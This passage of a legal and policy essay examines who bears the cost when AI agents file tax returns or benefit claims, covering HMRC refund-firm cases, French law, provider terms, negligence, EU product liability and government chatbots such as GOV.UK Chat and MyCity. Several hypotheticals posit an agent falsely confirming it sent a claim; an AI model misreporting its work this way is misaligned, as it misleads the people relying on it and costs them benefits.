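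HMRC paid the refunds and did not question them until more than two years later. Of the £3,086.24 it refunded for those four years, Apostle kept £740.70 and Lucas got £2,345.54. HMRC then assessed him for £3,065.60 for the same years, so he was £720 worse off than if he had never claimed. With a fifth year, the bill came to £3,576.60. In *Dennis Lucas v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal had "a great deal of sympathy" for him but dismissed his appeal. He had authorised Apostle to claim a rebate, and it did so by filing the returns. The tribunal contrasted him with a Mr Robson, who had escaped a similar assessment because the firm he used had filed a return without authority and claimed relief for investments he knew nothing about.

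The firm's dishonesty gave HMRC more time to pursue the client. HMRC normally has four years to reopen a tax year, but six if the taxpayer was careless and twenty if he acted deliberately. The tribunal found that Lucas himself had not brought about the loss of tax. But the law also counts the conduct of "another person acting on behalf of" the taxpayer, and Apostle had acted deliberately, so HMRC could go back to the two oldest years. An AI agent is not a person, so to use the longer limits against its user, HMRC would probably have to show that the user was careless, or that the provider had acted on the user's behalf.

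The tribunal understood that more than 800 people were in Lucas's position. Some owed far more than he did, including Lee Osborne, whom HMRC asked for £21,235 after Apostle had claimed £19,000 for him, according to THP's *Tax rebate schemes*. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that HMRC told MPs in May 2023 that it would not prosecute or fine Apostle's former clients, but that it still wanted the money back and offered to let them pay in instalments. Apostle maintained that its claims had followed the rules and accepted no liability for the repayments. The clients could in principle sue the firm, but it had failed by the time of Lucas's hearing.

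In a later case, *Yasir Badoume v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the tribunal concluded that Welcome Accountancy Services had made up the expenses it claimed for Badoume. The firm claimed over £21,000 for 2021–22, when his income was £88,247. Its mileage schedule showed 13,718 miles of business travel in eight months, although the car had covered only 10,700 miles in the whole year. HMRC had paid the refunds to Welcome, and it is not known how much Badoume received.

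Parliament responded with the Finance Act 2026. Since May 2026, firms have had to start registering with HMRC before they can file for clients. *Inside a fake tax refund factory* (2026), by the think tank Tax Policy Associates, lists fines of up to £10,000 for firms that ignore the rules and for the people who control them, and penalties of up to 100% of the lost tax for advisers who intentionally cause the loss. HMRC can also demand the client files. Tax Policy Associates doubts that registration will stop dishonest firms, because they can log in with a client's own details and appear to be the client. Americans call advisers who do this "ghost" preparers. The think tank wants large civil penalties for any adviser who files this way in the course of business, with no need to prove dishonesty.

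HMRC cannot distinguish an honest AI agent that uses its owner's login from a ghost preparer. A ban on every service that files this way could therefore cover AI agents too, unless the law gave them another way to file.

HMRC has also stopped treating some clients' consent as valid. Up to 60,000 people signed up with another refund company, Tax Credits Ltd, through an online process that did not show them all the documents. HMRC was not satisfied that they had meant to sign over their refunds, and it announced in *Information for customers of Tax Credits Ltd* that it would repay many of them directly. This protected only people who were owed money, so it would not have helped Lucas, whose refund was never due.

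### France's right to make a mistake

HMRC's promise to recover the money from Apostle's clients but not punish them is close to a general rule in French law. The *Loi pour un Etat au service d’une société de confiance*, a 2018 law on trust between citizens and the state, covers anyone who breaks a rule for the first time or makes a factual error when giving information to a government office. The office may not fine them or withdraw a benefit as punishment if they correct the mistake, whether on their own initiative or when asked. The protection does not cover bad faith or fraud, which the office must prove if the person disputes it. Exceptions include penalties that EU law requires and rules on health, safety and the environment.

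Under French law, the woman would still have to repay the 1,950, but the office could not add a fine if she corrected her reports when it asked. The agent made the mistake 26 times, which complicates her case. She could argue that it was a single misunderstanding that nobody had pointed out to her, and this seems the better reading. Her argument would be much weaker if the office had corrected her in March and the agent was still averaging in June.

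The same law lets people ask an office to check whether they are following the rules, a provision JD Supra describes as a "right to review". Somebody who had just started using an agent could ask the office to check the agent's first few reports. If she had done this, the averaged earnings would have cost her a few hundred at most. But if many users' agents made such requests automatically, the offices would have another flood to deal with.

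### Whether people would blame the software

Critics of leniency worry that dishonest people will blame the software. The Wandering Tax Pro (2012), a tax preparer's blog, objected to *Olsen* as the first decision to uphold the "Turbo Tax Defense". If the excuse always works, the critics are right that repayment alone can't deter a dishonest claimant. Suppose a man knowingly claims 1,950 that he isn't due, and the office catches half of all such claims. If he only has to repay when caught, he gains 975 on average. A 20% penalty reduces his average gain to 780, and it would take a 100% penalty to reduce it to zero.

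Offices and courts already check good faith, and the results are mostly sensible. Olsen had bought better software because he did not understand a form, while the Busches had not looked at their return. France limits the damage further by protecting people only the first time. But Wood LLP, a tax law firm, asks how anyone can distinguish a software error from one the user made when entering the data.

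AI agents may make this easier in some cases, because a record of the conversation can show what the citizen told the agent. If the woman uploaded correct payslips and the agent averaged them, the mistake was not hers. The pattern of errors can also help, since somebody who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to report 600 in the fortnights when she earned nothing and lose 150 each time. The hard cases involve people who avoid finding out. A man might tell his agent to get the largest refund it can and approve the total without asking what it is for. Lucas did something similar with a human firm, and the tribunal did not think he had caused the loss. Someone who did the same after seeing colleagues receive demands from HMRC would deserve less sympathy.

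The reply is convincing on penalties. An office that believes a liar's excuse still gets its money back, and fining an honest person for a misreading she could not have spotted doesn't make her more careful. The reply is less convincing on recovery, where a successful excuse lets the person keep money that was never due. Social Security therefore has good reason to require more than innocence before it waives a debt. Universal Credit is harder to defend, because the woman could be blameless and unable to afford the repayments, and still be unable to appeal to a tribunal against DWP's refusal to waive them.

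## What the companies that build and sell agents can be held to

A citizen harmed by her agent's mistake can try to recover the cost from the agent's provider, but she first has to show a loss. Repaying an overpayment is not usually a loss, because she was never entitled to the money. Once the woman in the averaged-earnings case has repaid her 1,950, she has what she would have received if her earnings had been reported correctly. She could claim only for additional costs such as a penalty or bank charges.

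She does lose money if the office corrects only the overpaid fortnights, because she then ends the year 1,950 short. Losses are also clear when an agent fails to file at all. Suppose an agent falsely confirms that it has sent a claim, and the office does not backdate benefits. A claimant who is out of work and discovers this after eight fortnights has lost eight payments of 700, or 5,600.

### What the contracts promise

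To win a claim for breach of contract, a citizen must show that the provider broke a promise and so caused her loss. Providers of general assistants promise very little. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on 6 November 2025. None of the companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all made users liable for the output. The companies could also change the service without notice, so an agent that fills in a form correctly in March may not do so in June.

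Some terms now deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and for setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, add that people use its output at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for everything Claude does for them and tell them not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. A citizen who followed that advice would check every field of every form, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

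Tax software companies promise more. H&R Block guaranteed its program's arithmetic for 2024 returns and would reimburse up to $10,000 in penalties and interest. Intuit's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* covers, for seven years, penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in its TurboTax program. Intuit tells customers making a claim that they still owe the tax. They must submit the claim within 30 days of the first penalty notice.

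| Company | What it promises | Most it will pay | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | No accuracy | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No indirect losses |
| OpenAI, European consumers | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed cap | No losses from events beyond its reasonable control |
| Anthropic | No accuracy | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Excludes all damages where the law allows |
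| H&R Block, 2024 returns | Correct arithmetic | $10,000 | No extra tax without a paid plan; no errors in the customer's or imported information |
| Intuit, TurboTax | Correct calculations | The penalties and interest | No extra tax |

A person who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic under these caps, even if the unsent claim cost her $5,600. Anthropic also requires users to cover its costs if their use of the service leads somebody else to sue it. OpenAI requires this only of businesses, but its American users give up the right to bring a class action, often the only affordable way to seek compensation for a mistake that cost thousands of people $200 each. They can still sue individually in small claims court.

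The tax guarantees cover the part of the work that a company can test most thoroughly before selling the program. They would not help much with an agent's typical mistakes. In the invented case, for example, the agent averaged 0 and 1,200 correctly to get 600, so a guarantee against arithmetic errors would not apply. H&R Block also excludes wrong information that arrives through an automatic import, and this exclusion would apply to much of the work of an agent that collects payslips itself.

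OpenAI gives consumers in Europe better terms. Its *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to reasonable skill and care, make it responsible for losses caused by its breach or reasonably foreseeable at the outset, and let consumers sue in their local courts. It is easy to foresee that someone will lose money if an agent falsely confirms a benefit claim. However, the European contract also includes the clause that makes users responsible for an agent's actions, and that clause prevails if it conflicts with these terms.

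A court could refuse to enforce that clause. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms are potentially unfair because they make users responsible for output that depends on a model users cannot inspect and on hidden instructions from the provider. This argument is convincing when an agent misapplies a tax table, but less so when it enters a wrong wage that the citizen could have checked against her payslip.

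If the provider is a small firm using another company's model, the citizen normally has no contract with the model's developer. The firm does, but it may not be able to pass the cost of a mistake on to the developer. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers solely responsible for how they use the output and for checking its accuracy. OpenAI offers many of them protection against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, but its service terms contain no equivalent for a wrong figure on a form.

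### What DoNotPay promised its subscribers

A company can be held liable for its advertising even when its contract disclaims all responsibility. DoNotPay, an American company that started by helping people contest parking tickets, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceiving customers. The FTC said DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work.

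DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC finalised its order in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also had to stop advertising its service as a substitute for a professional unless it had evidence to support the claim.

The FTC did not have to prove that anyone had lost a case because of the chatbot. The law on deceptive practices requires only that a statement is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. A company that advertises accurate benefit claims could therefore face enforcement action before any customer loses money, and a disclaimer in the small print would not normally excuse a misleading headline.

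Laws against misleading claims are a weak form of redress for individuals. People cannot sue under the FTC Act. State consumer laws often let them sue, but they usually have to show that the misleading claim cost them money. These laws also work best against specialised products, because a company that sells a general assistant and never mentions government benefits has made no specific claim for a regulator to test.

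### Why negligence rarely covers lost money

A citizen without a useful contract could sue for negligence. She must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused a loss that was not too remote. Courts readily recognise a duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property, but they are much more reluctant to recognise one when the only loss is money, which lawyers call pure economic loss.

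The English case *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows which financial losses courts will compensate. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. Courts fear that a single mistake could otherwise make somebody liable to everyone it inconveniences. A benefit that never arrives can't be recovered either, because it is also a financial loss without property damage.

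English law makes an exception for people who take responsibility for a task that somebody else relies on. The House of Lords established it in *Hedley Byrne* (1964), a case about a bank's reference for a company that later failed. The bank escaped liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Providers use disclaimers to try to avoid liability in the same way.

A disclaimer does not always protect a business from a consumer's claim. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a woman bought a modest house after a surveyor working for her lender reported that it needed no essential repairs. A chimney later collapsed. The surveyor had disclaimed liability, but the House of Lords found the disclaimer unreasonable. Lord Griffiths considered the parties' bargaining power, whether she could practically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was and who could best bear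 the loss. A benefit claimant who can't afford an adviser resembles the buyer in most of these respects. The main differences are that the buyer had paid for the survey, while many people use an assistant for free, and that inspecting a house for obvious defects is a well-understood job.

American courts allow claims for pure economic loss against professionals such as lawyers and accountants, but they have mostly refused to recognise "computer malpractice" claims against software companies.

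The citizen also has to prove what would have happened if the agent had worked. *Perry v Raleys* (2019) is a close precedent, although it concerned solicitors rather than an AI agent. A retired miner said that their negligence had cost him a payment under a government compensation scheme for hand injuries. The UK Supreme Court required him to prove that he would probably have made an honest claim. He failed because the trial judge had found that he did not need the help with household tasks that the payment was meant to cover. If a claimant proves this, the court estimates the chance that the claim would have succeeded. A 60% chance of receiving 5,600 would be worth 3,360.

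It is less clear how much care a provider must take. The Singapore working group, whose members included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, considered what each company controls. According to IMDA, a model's developer could reasonably train it to follow instructions and disclose where it fails to, while the company that builds the agent could test it and give users a way to approve actions. By that reasoning, the provider of a benefits agent should test it on fluctuating earnings, because model developers cannot test their models on every country's forms. For products sold to the general public, the group suggested judging users by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do.

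Existing law requires a company to foresee the type of harm but not the way it came about. The group discussed this as an answer to providers who argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A company that sells help with benefit claims can foresee that its customers may lose benefits, even if it never imagined that the agent would average their earnings. Some members went further and argued that everyone knows agents act unpredictably, so companies that release them have accepted the risk.

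California has barred a related defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove her case, and the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Because the law also covers users, a citizen whose agent took someone else's nursery place could not use this defense if that person sued her.

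Some members of the Singapore group considered it nearly impossible for a claimant to find out what went wrong inside a model. Herbosch sees less of a problem, because courts already handle medical cases in which nobody can be sure how a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court may infer fault from the circumstances when a self-driving car runs a red light. A tax return that uses the wrong year's poverty line is similar, because the error is visible on the form. For claims about benefits, the rule on pure economic loss is probably a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of finding out what went wrong inside the model.

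### Europe's new rules on defective products

Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A new EU directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect or causal link seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent.

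These rules generally don't cover a citizen's loss, though they would be very useful to her if they did. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. They don't cover pure economic loss, so she can't claim for a missing benefit payment alone. A person who developed depression after her agent's mistake led to a false fraud accusation might have a claim. So might someone whose agent deleted the only copies of her payslips, because compensation extends to financial losses caused by damage to data.

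The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims and left each country to decide which losses counted. That might have helped claimants in France, where the law does not rule out pure economic loss as a category. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

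Outside Europe, product liability is even less promising. Most American states do not apply it to purely financial losses, and it is uncertain whether an agent is a product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that software has features of both products and services, and argues that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Suppliers of services are usually liable only for negligence. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses caused by AI, according to IMDA.

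### The duties of paid human helpers

People who do this work for money often have duties that no contract can remove. The duties vary widely between professions.

| | Paid tax preparer, US | Non-lawyer Social Security representative, US | Immigration adviser, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Needs an identification number from the IRS | The claimant appoints them in writing | Must register with the Immigration Advice Authority or belong to another approved profession |
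| Competence | No federal exam | Must be of good character and able to help; needs an exam to receive fees directly from the agency | Must pass an assessment for the level of work |
| Penalties | At least $1,000 for an unreasonable position on a return, or $5,000 if reckless or wilful | Suspension or disqualification | Up to two years in prison for advising without registration |
| Insurance | None under federal law | Needed to receive fees directly from the agency | Compulsory |

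The IRS tried to fill the gap in the first column by introducing competence tests for preparers, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the agency had no power to require them. Some states, including Oregon, have their own tests.

An AI agent cannot hold any of these positions. The IRS gives its numbers to individuals, and Social Security accepts only individuals as representatives, so even a law firm cannot be one. The agent can still do the work if the citizen or a human representative formally submits it.

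The company behind an agent may be covered by the laws on tax preparers and immigration advice. The American definition of a tax preparer includes companies, and in rulings from 1985 the IRS accepted that a firm could be one if its computer program made substantive tax decisions, as opposed to giving mechanical help such as typing. There is therefore a good argument that a provider is a preparer if it charges for an agent that decides which deductions to claim. The British ban on unregistered immigration advice applies to any person who gives it in the course of a business, and in British law a company is a person. An unregistered provider that sold an agent for visa applications could be breaking the law, even though the software itself could never register.

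Legislators could extend some of these duties to providers more easily than others. Registration would give public offices an identifying number, which they lack today when an agent uses a citizen's login. Testing would arguably work better for software than for people, because an examiner can give a program thousands of invented cases and repeat them after every update. A penalty for each return would need more thought, because a human preparer who takes an unreasonable position on ten returns risks $10,000, but a provider whose agent does so on 1,800 would risk $1.8 million. That amount may be fair if the provider ignored complaints, but excessive if it fixed the problem within a day.

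Insurance would help the citizen most directly, because a right to sue is of little use against a firm that has failed, as Apostle Accounting had. But insurance pays only if the provider is liable.

### Whether providers should pay without being at fault

Under strict liability, a provider would pay for losses its agent caused, no matter how careful the provider had been. The main economic argument for this is that whoever can prevent a mistake most cheaply should bear its cost. Gabison and Xian explain that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, or to fix one they do recognise.

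An example shows how this changes a provider's incentives. Suppose 100,000 people use a benefits agent, and each year its mistakes cost 1% of them $1,000 each, for a total of $1 million. The provider could halve these losses by spending $200,000 on better testing. If it had to compensate everyone in full, the testing would save it $500,000 in compensation, so it would be worth paying for. If its terms capped liability at $100 a person, it would owe at most $100,000 and the testing would save it only $50,000, so it would be better off leaving the mistakes in place. Full compensation would also spread the losses across all users, because adding $10 to each user's annual price would cover them even without better testing.

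Opponents reply that many mistakes begin with the user, and that a provider should not have to pay when someone forgets to mention a second job. Some members of the Singapore group worried that people would use agents carelessly if they bore none of the risk. Herbosch explains that strict liability works best when the harm does not depend on how careful the victim was. That condition holds when an agent misreads a rule or falsely confirms a claim, but not when the mistake concerns a fact that only the citizen knows. Strict liability could therefore exclude errors caused by false information from the user, as the tax software guarantees do, while still covering an agent that invents a rent figure instead of asking for it.

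Members of the group also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. The objection is only partly right, because a company that tests its agent well will have fewer losses to pay for.

The worry about free tools is more serious. A company that earns nothing from a user cannot add $10 to the price, so it might stop its assistant from helping with benefits. People who can't afford an adviser would lose the most. Gabison and Xian add that providers cannot anticipate how people will use a general agent, so they face risks they cannot quantify. Courts may be unwilling to go this far on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider the technology socially useful.

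The objection is much weaker for an agent sold specifically to file tax returns or benefit claims. Its provider knows what people will use it for, charges them for it and can estimate the losses, which rarely exceed the benefit plus any penalty. The Singapore group discussed similar limits on strict liability, such as applying it only to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, and capping the amount. For filings, strict liability could sensibly cover paid agents that submit forms themselves, with a cap high enough to replace several months of benefit. Free assistants that only draft text would remain subject to negligence law.

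Such a law would also need to set out how the companies in the chain share liability. IMDA describes a scheme in which one company compensates the victim first and then recovers a share from the others according to their responsibility. The citizen could claim without knowing whether the model or the software around it had failed. But a small provider could still have to pay for a developer's mistake unless the law overrode contracts that put all the responsibility on the developer's customers.

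## When the agent belongs to the state

Suppose the woman with alternating earnings had used an assistant built by the benefit office, and that assistant had averaged her pay. The office would have chosen the software and written its instructions, and could have tested it on fluctuating earnings before launch. The office would have paid her based on figures from its own system, and a year later it would decide whether those figures were false and whether she had to repay the 1,950. She could argue that the office made the mistake.

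The agency seems the right party to hold responsible. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether responsibility for a public body's AI should fall on the official who relied on its output, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it. When a citizen uses the assistant directly, no official has relied on its output, and the citizen did not choose the vendor. The agency, unlike the citizen, can set standards in its contract with the vendor and claim under that contract if the software falls short. However, the law may not hold the agency responsible, because the relevant rules concern advice from officials.

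### How official assistants have performed

Most states' agents still only answer questions, so the evidence is about advice. The Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's website, has published the most evidence. Its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, finds passages in the site's guidance that resemble the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from them. After another model checks the answer, the user sees it with links to the pages it came from.

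In a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a later pilot in the government's app, 641 users asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, out of 100 people with such a question, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get one with something wrong or missing, and 12 get none.

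A partial answer can cost someone money. For example, a parent might learn how to apply for Tax-Free Childcare but not that she can't receive it alongside Universal Credit. The Government Digital Service scored the answers itself and has not published how many of the inaccurate ones would have cost someone money. Its finding that 73% of app users thought the assistant useful is based on 45 survey responses, so the true share could easily be 13 points higher or lower.

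In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot, part of its MyCity project, to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters from two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024 and got answers that would have led businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of their employees' tips. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the city left the chatbot online after the errors became public. The Markup and THE CITY's reporters chose their own questions, so their tests don't show how often it was wrong.

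Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to StateScoop. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor's office confirmed in January 2026 that it planned to take the chatbot down. An employer who had followed the chatbot's advice on tips would still owe the money to the staff. The city could have waived its own fines, but not the workers' claims.

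There is no comparable evidence for America.gov or Diia.AI. Neither government appears to have published an error rate, and the user and certificate numbers Ukraine's ministry has released do not show how often its agent is wrong. The executive order behind America.gov promises that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). But executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

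### What users are told about relying on the answers

The MyCity chatbot originally carried a note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the reporters published their findings, the city added stronger warnings, which THE CITY (2024) quoted: "Always double-check its information using the provided links" and "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". A city spokesperson defended the chatbot by pointing to such warnings, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024).

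The British position is similar. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of the version tested in autumn 2025, states that the assistant "does not replace official advice or decision-making processes" and that users are encouraged to check the linked pages. America.gov ended an answer about presidential term limits with "I am not giving legal advice" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

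These warnings are honest, and the links help people who can follow the guidance. But many people ask an assistant because they could not follow the guidance. The British government also hopes the chatbot will take over some of its helplines' work. Some of its call centres handle around 100,000 calls a day, and internal research suggested that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries (Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026)). If people have fewer rights after a wrong answer from the chatbot than after one from an official, moving enquiries to the chatbot reduces their protection without any change in the law.

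### Four legal answers to wrong official advice

Wrong advice mainly harms people by leading them to expect something the law does not give them or to miss something it does. Courts find the second harm easier to repair because the office can pay without going beyond the statute.

American law gives little help with either. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), farmers in Idaho told a local committee that they were replanting 400 acres of failed winter wheat with spring wheat. The committee, acting for a federal insurer, assured them the whole crop was insurable and sent in their application, which didn't mention the replanting. Drought destroyed most of the crop. The insurer refused to pay because a published regulation excluded replanted wheat, and the Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that people who deal with the government take the risk that its representatives exceed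 their authority.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule. He worked extra hours as a bus driver and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice cannot entitle anyone to a payment from the Treasury that Congress has not authorised. It left open whether such advice could ever bind the government in other kinds of case.

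Congress and the agencies have made some exceptions, but whether these cover chatbots depends on their wording. Someone who failed to claim Social Security because an "officer or employee" of the agency misinformed them about their eligibility can count as having applied on the day of the misinformation, but a chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee. A separate, wider rule on overpayments treats a person as without fault, and waives recovery, if they accepted the money because they relied on a wrong interpretation of the law from an "official source" within the agency. If a Social Security assistant told the woman to average her earnings, she would have a good argument for keeping the $1,950.

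English law sometimes protects a legitimate expectation, which is one that a public body created by a promise or settled practice. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live in a particular home for as long as she chose. The Court of Appeal ruled that closing the home would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Courts generally do not make a public body act beyond its legal powers. K, the Universal Credit claimant who defeated a demand for repayment, did not face that obstacle, because the law allows the department to recover overpayments but does not require it to.

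A chatbot's answer will seldom qualify as a promise. *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, requires the official statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and requires the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. GOV.UK Chat gives general guidance without having seen the user's case, and reminds the user to check the answer. An assistant that had read a citizen's file and confirmed in her online account that her claim was correct would come much closer to making a promise.

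German social law is the most generous of the four. Benefit offices have a statutory duty to advise people on their rights. If an office breaches this duty and someone loses out because of it, they can use the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, a claim developed by the courts, to be put in the position they would have been in with correct advice. They do not have to prove that an official was careless. The office must also volunteer advice when the person's file shows an obviously useful option.

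Suppose an office's own assistant falsely confirmed that a citizen had claimed a benefit, and the citizen lost eight payments of 700. If only the application was missing, the office could treat the claim as made on the day of the confirmation and pay the 5,600. This remedy is limited to what the office can lawfully do, so it would not have given the Idaho farmers insurance for their wheat. It also cannot make up for every missing fact. For example, German courts have refused to treat people as registered unemployed when they had not registered.

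*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a company's chatbot, not a public office's. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that he should have followed the link and that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

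The official assistants in Britain and New York also rely on links to correct their mistakes, so their users can draw a good argument from *Moffatt*. The case has limited legal force because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. In the United States, the law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation, so Moffatt would probably have lost against a federal agency.

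None of these rules was written for a state agent that both gives advice and submits the form, but they can be extended by analogy to cover one.

| | What a misadvised person can get | If the state's agent also submits the form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually nothing beyond what the statute allows | *Merrill* is close, because the committee forwarded an incomplete application, and the farmers lost |
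| England | Sometimes the benefit of a clear promise | A confirmation that her own claim is correct is closer to a promise than general guidance is |
| Germany | The position that correct advice would have given her | It fits well, because offices must also help people make clear and complete applications |
| Canada (*Moffatt*) | Compensation for careless misinformation | Treating software as part of its operator would cover what it does as well as what it tells people |

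The American rule is hardest to defend when the agent submits the form. The Court in *Merrill* expected the farmers to know the published regulation. If the office's software completed a citizen's form, she would have to know the regulation, notice that the software had misapplied it, and correct the office's work. A fairer rule would still limit her benefit to what the law provides, but would restore missed deadlines and rule out penalties for errors the software introduced.

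### When guidance is simpler than the law

In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that an assistant can mislead people without malfunctioning. They studied tools such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of questions and then gives an answer. They call it "simplexity" when guidance presents unsettled or complicated law as if it were simple, without explaining the law or making the simplification obvious.

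For example, a self-employed taxpayer can generally deduct the cost of a course that improves skills she already uses, but not of one that qualifies her for a new trade. Many courses arguably do both. A tool that has to answer yes or no will decide the question for her. If the answer is no, she pays tax she may not owe and never learns that she could have argued for the deduction. If the answer is yes, she claims the deduction, but the IRS can still challenge it.

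Blank and Osofsky worry most about inequality. A wealthy taxpayer can pay an adviser to explain the doubtful cases and can often escape a penalty by showing that she relied on the advice in good faith. The user of a free official tool gets a more confident answer and less protection. If the IRS gives wrong written advice to a taxpayer who asked in writing, it must cancel any penalty that results, but it tells users of the Interactive Tax Assistant that the tool's answers do not count as such advice.

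The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, commissioned a study from the two professors and adopted Recommendation 2022-3 in June 2022. The Conference advises agencies to be open about the limits of automated guidance when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and to let users keep a dated record of their conversation. Agencies should also decide whether good-faith reliance on a tool can be a defence against penalties, and publish the decision. An agency that believes it can depart from its tool's guidance should say so prominently in the tool.

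The recommendation does not bind agencies, and an agency could comply by announcing that nobody may rely on its tool. The dated record is probably the most useful part of the recommendation. Language models can explain exceptions and ask follow-up questions, so they are less prone to oversimplify than a fixed questionnaire. But they may answer the same question differently on different days, and a citizen without a copy of the conversation would struggle to prove what the assistant told her.

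### The conflict of loyalty

A human adviser who helps with a benefit claim is supposed to be on the claimant's side. An AI assistant may be run by the office that pays the benefit, which also has other aims, such as controlling spending and preventing fraud.

The state's agent could underclaim for a citizen without anyone intending it. The main British disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, treats a person as able to do something only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. Someone who can walk 100 metres but then has to rest for an hour may answer that she can walk 100 metres. A welfare adviser would ask what happens afterwards, but an assistant designed to complete forms quickly might not, and the resulting claim would look accurate. Benefit offices routinely look for overpayments but have much less reason to look for money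 that nobody claimed.

The operator can also change the answers at any time. On the day America.gov opened, the chatbot told reporters that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 presidential election. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began refusing "political questions" (Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The episode didn't involve benefits, and private companies can alter their assistants just as fast. But a minister under pressure to cut spending could have an assistant stop mentioning a benefit without changing the law or announcing the change.

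Confidentiality is another problem. A woman might ask whether she still counts as single if her boyfriend stays four nights a week. A lawyer would have to keep her question confidential, but if the benefit office's assistant stored it with her claim, an investigator could use it as evidence against her.

Existing assistants avoid much of this risk because they hold little information about their users. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions containing an email address, phone number or card number. In the 2025 test, the Government Digital Service kept questions and answers for 12 months, gave its own AI team access to them and had no agreements to share them. According to its privacy page, America.gov does not save conversations. But *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (The News International, 2026) reports that people can upload letters from federal agencies, and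 they will need to sign in once the portal handles applications. The executive order rules out a centralised system of records, but Bureaucracy Times points out that it does not address what logs the shared login will create.

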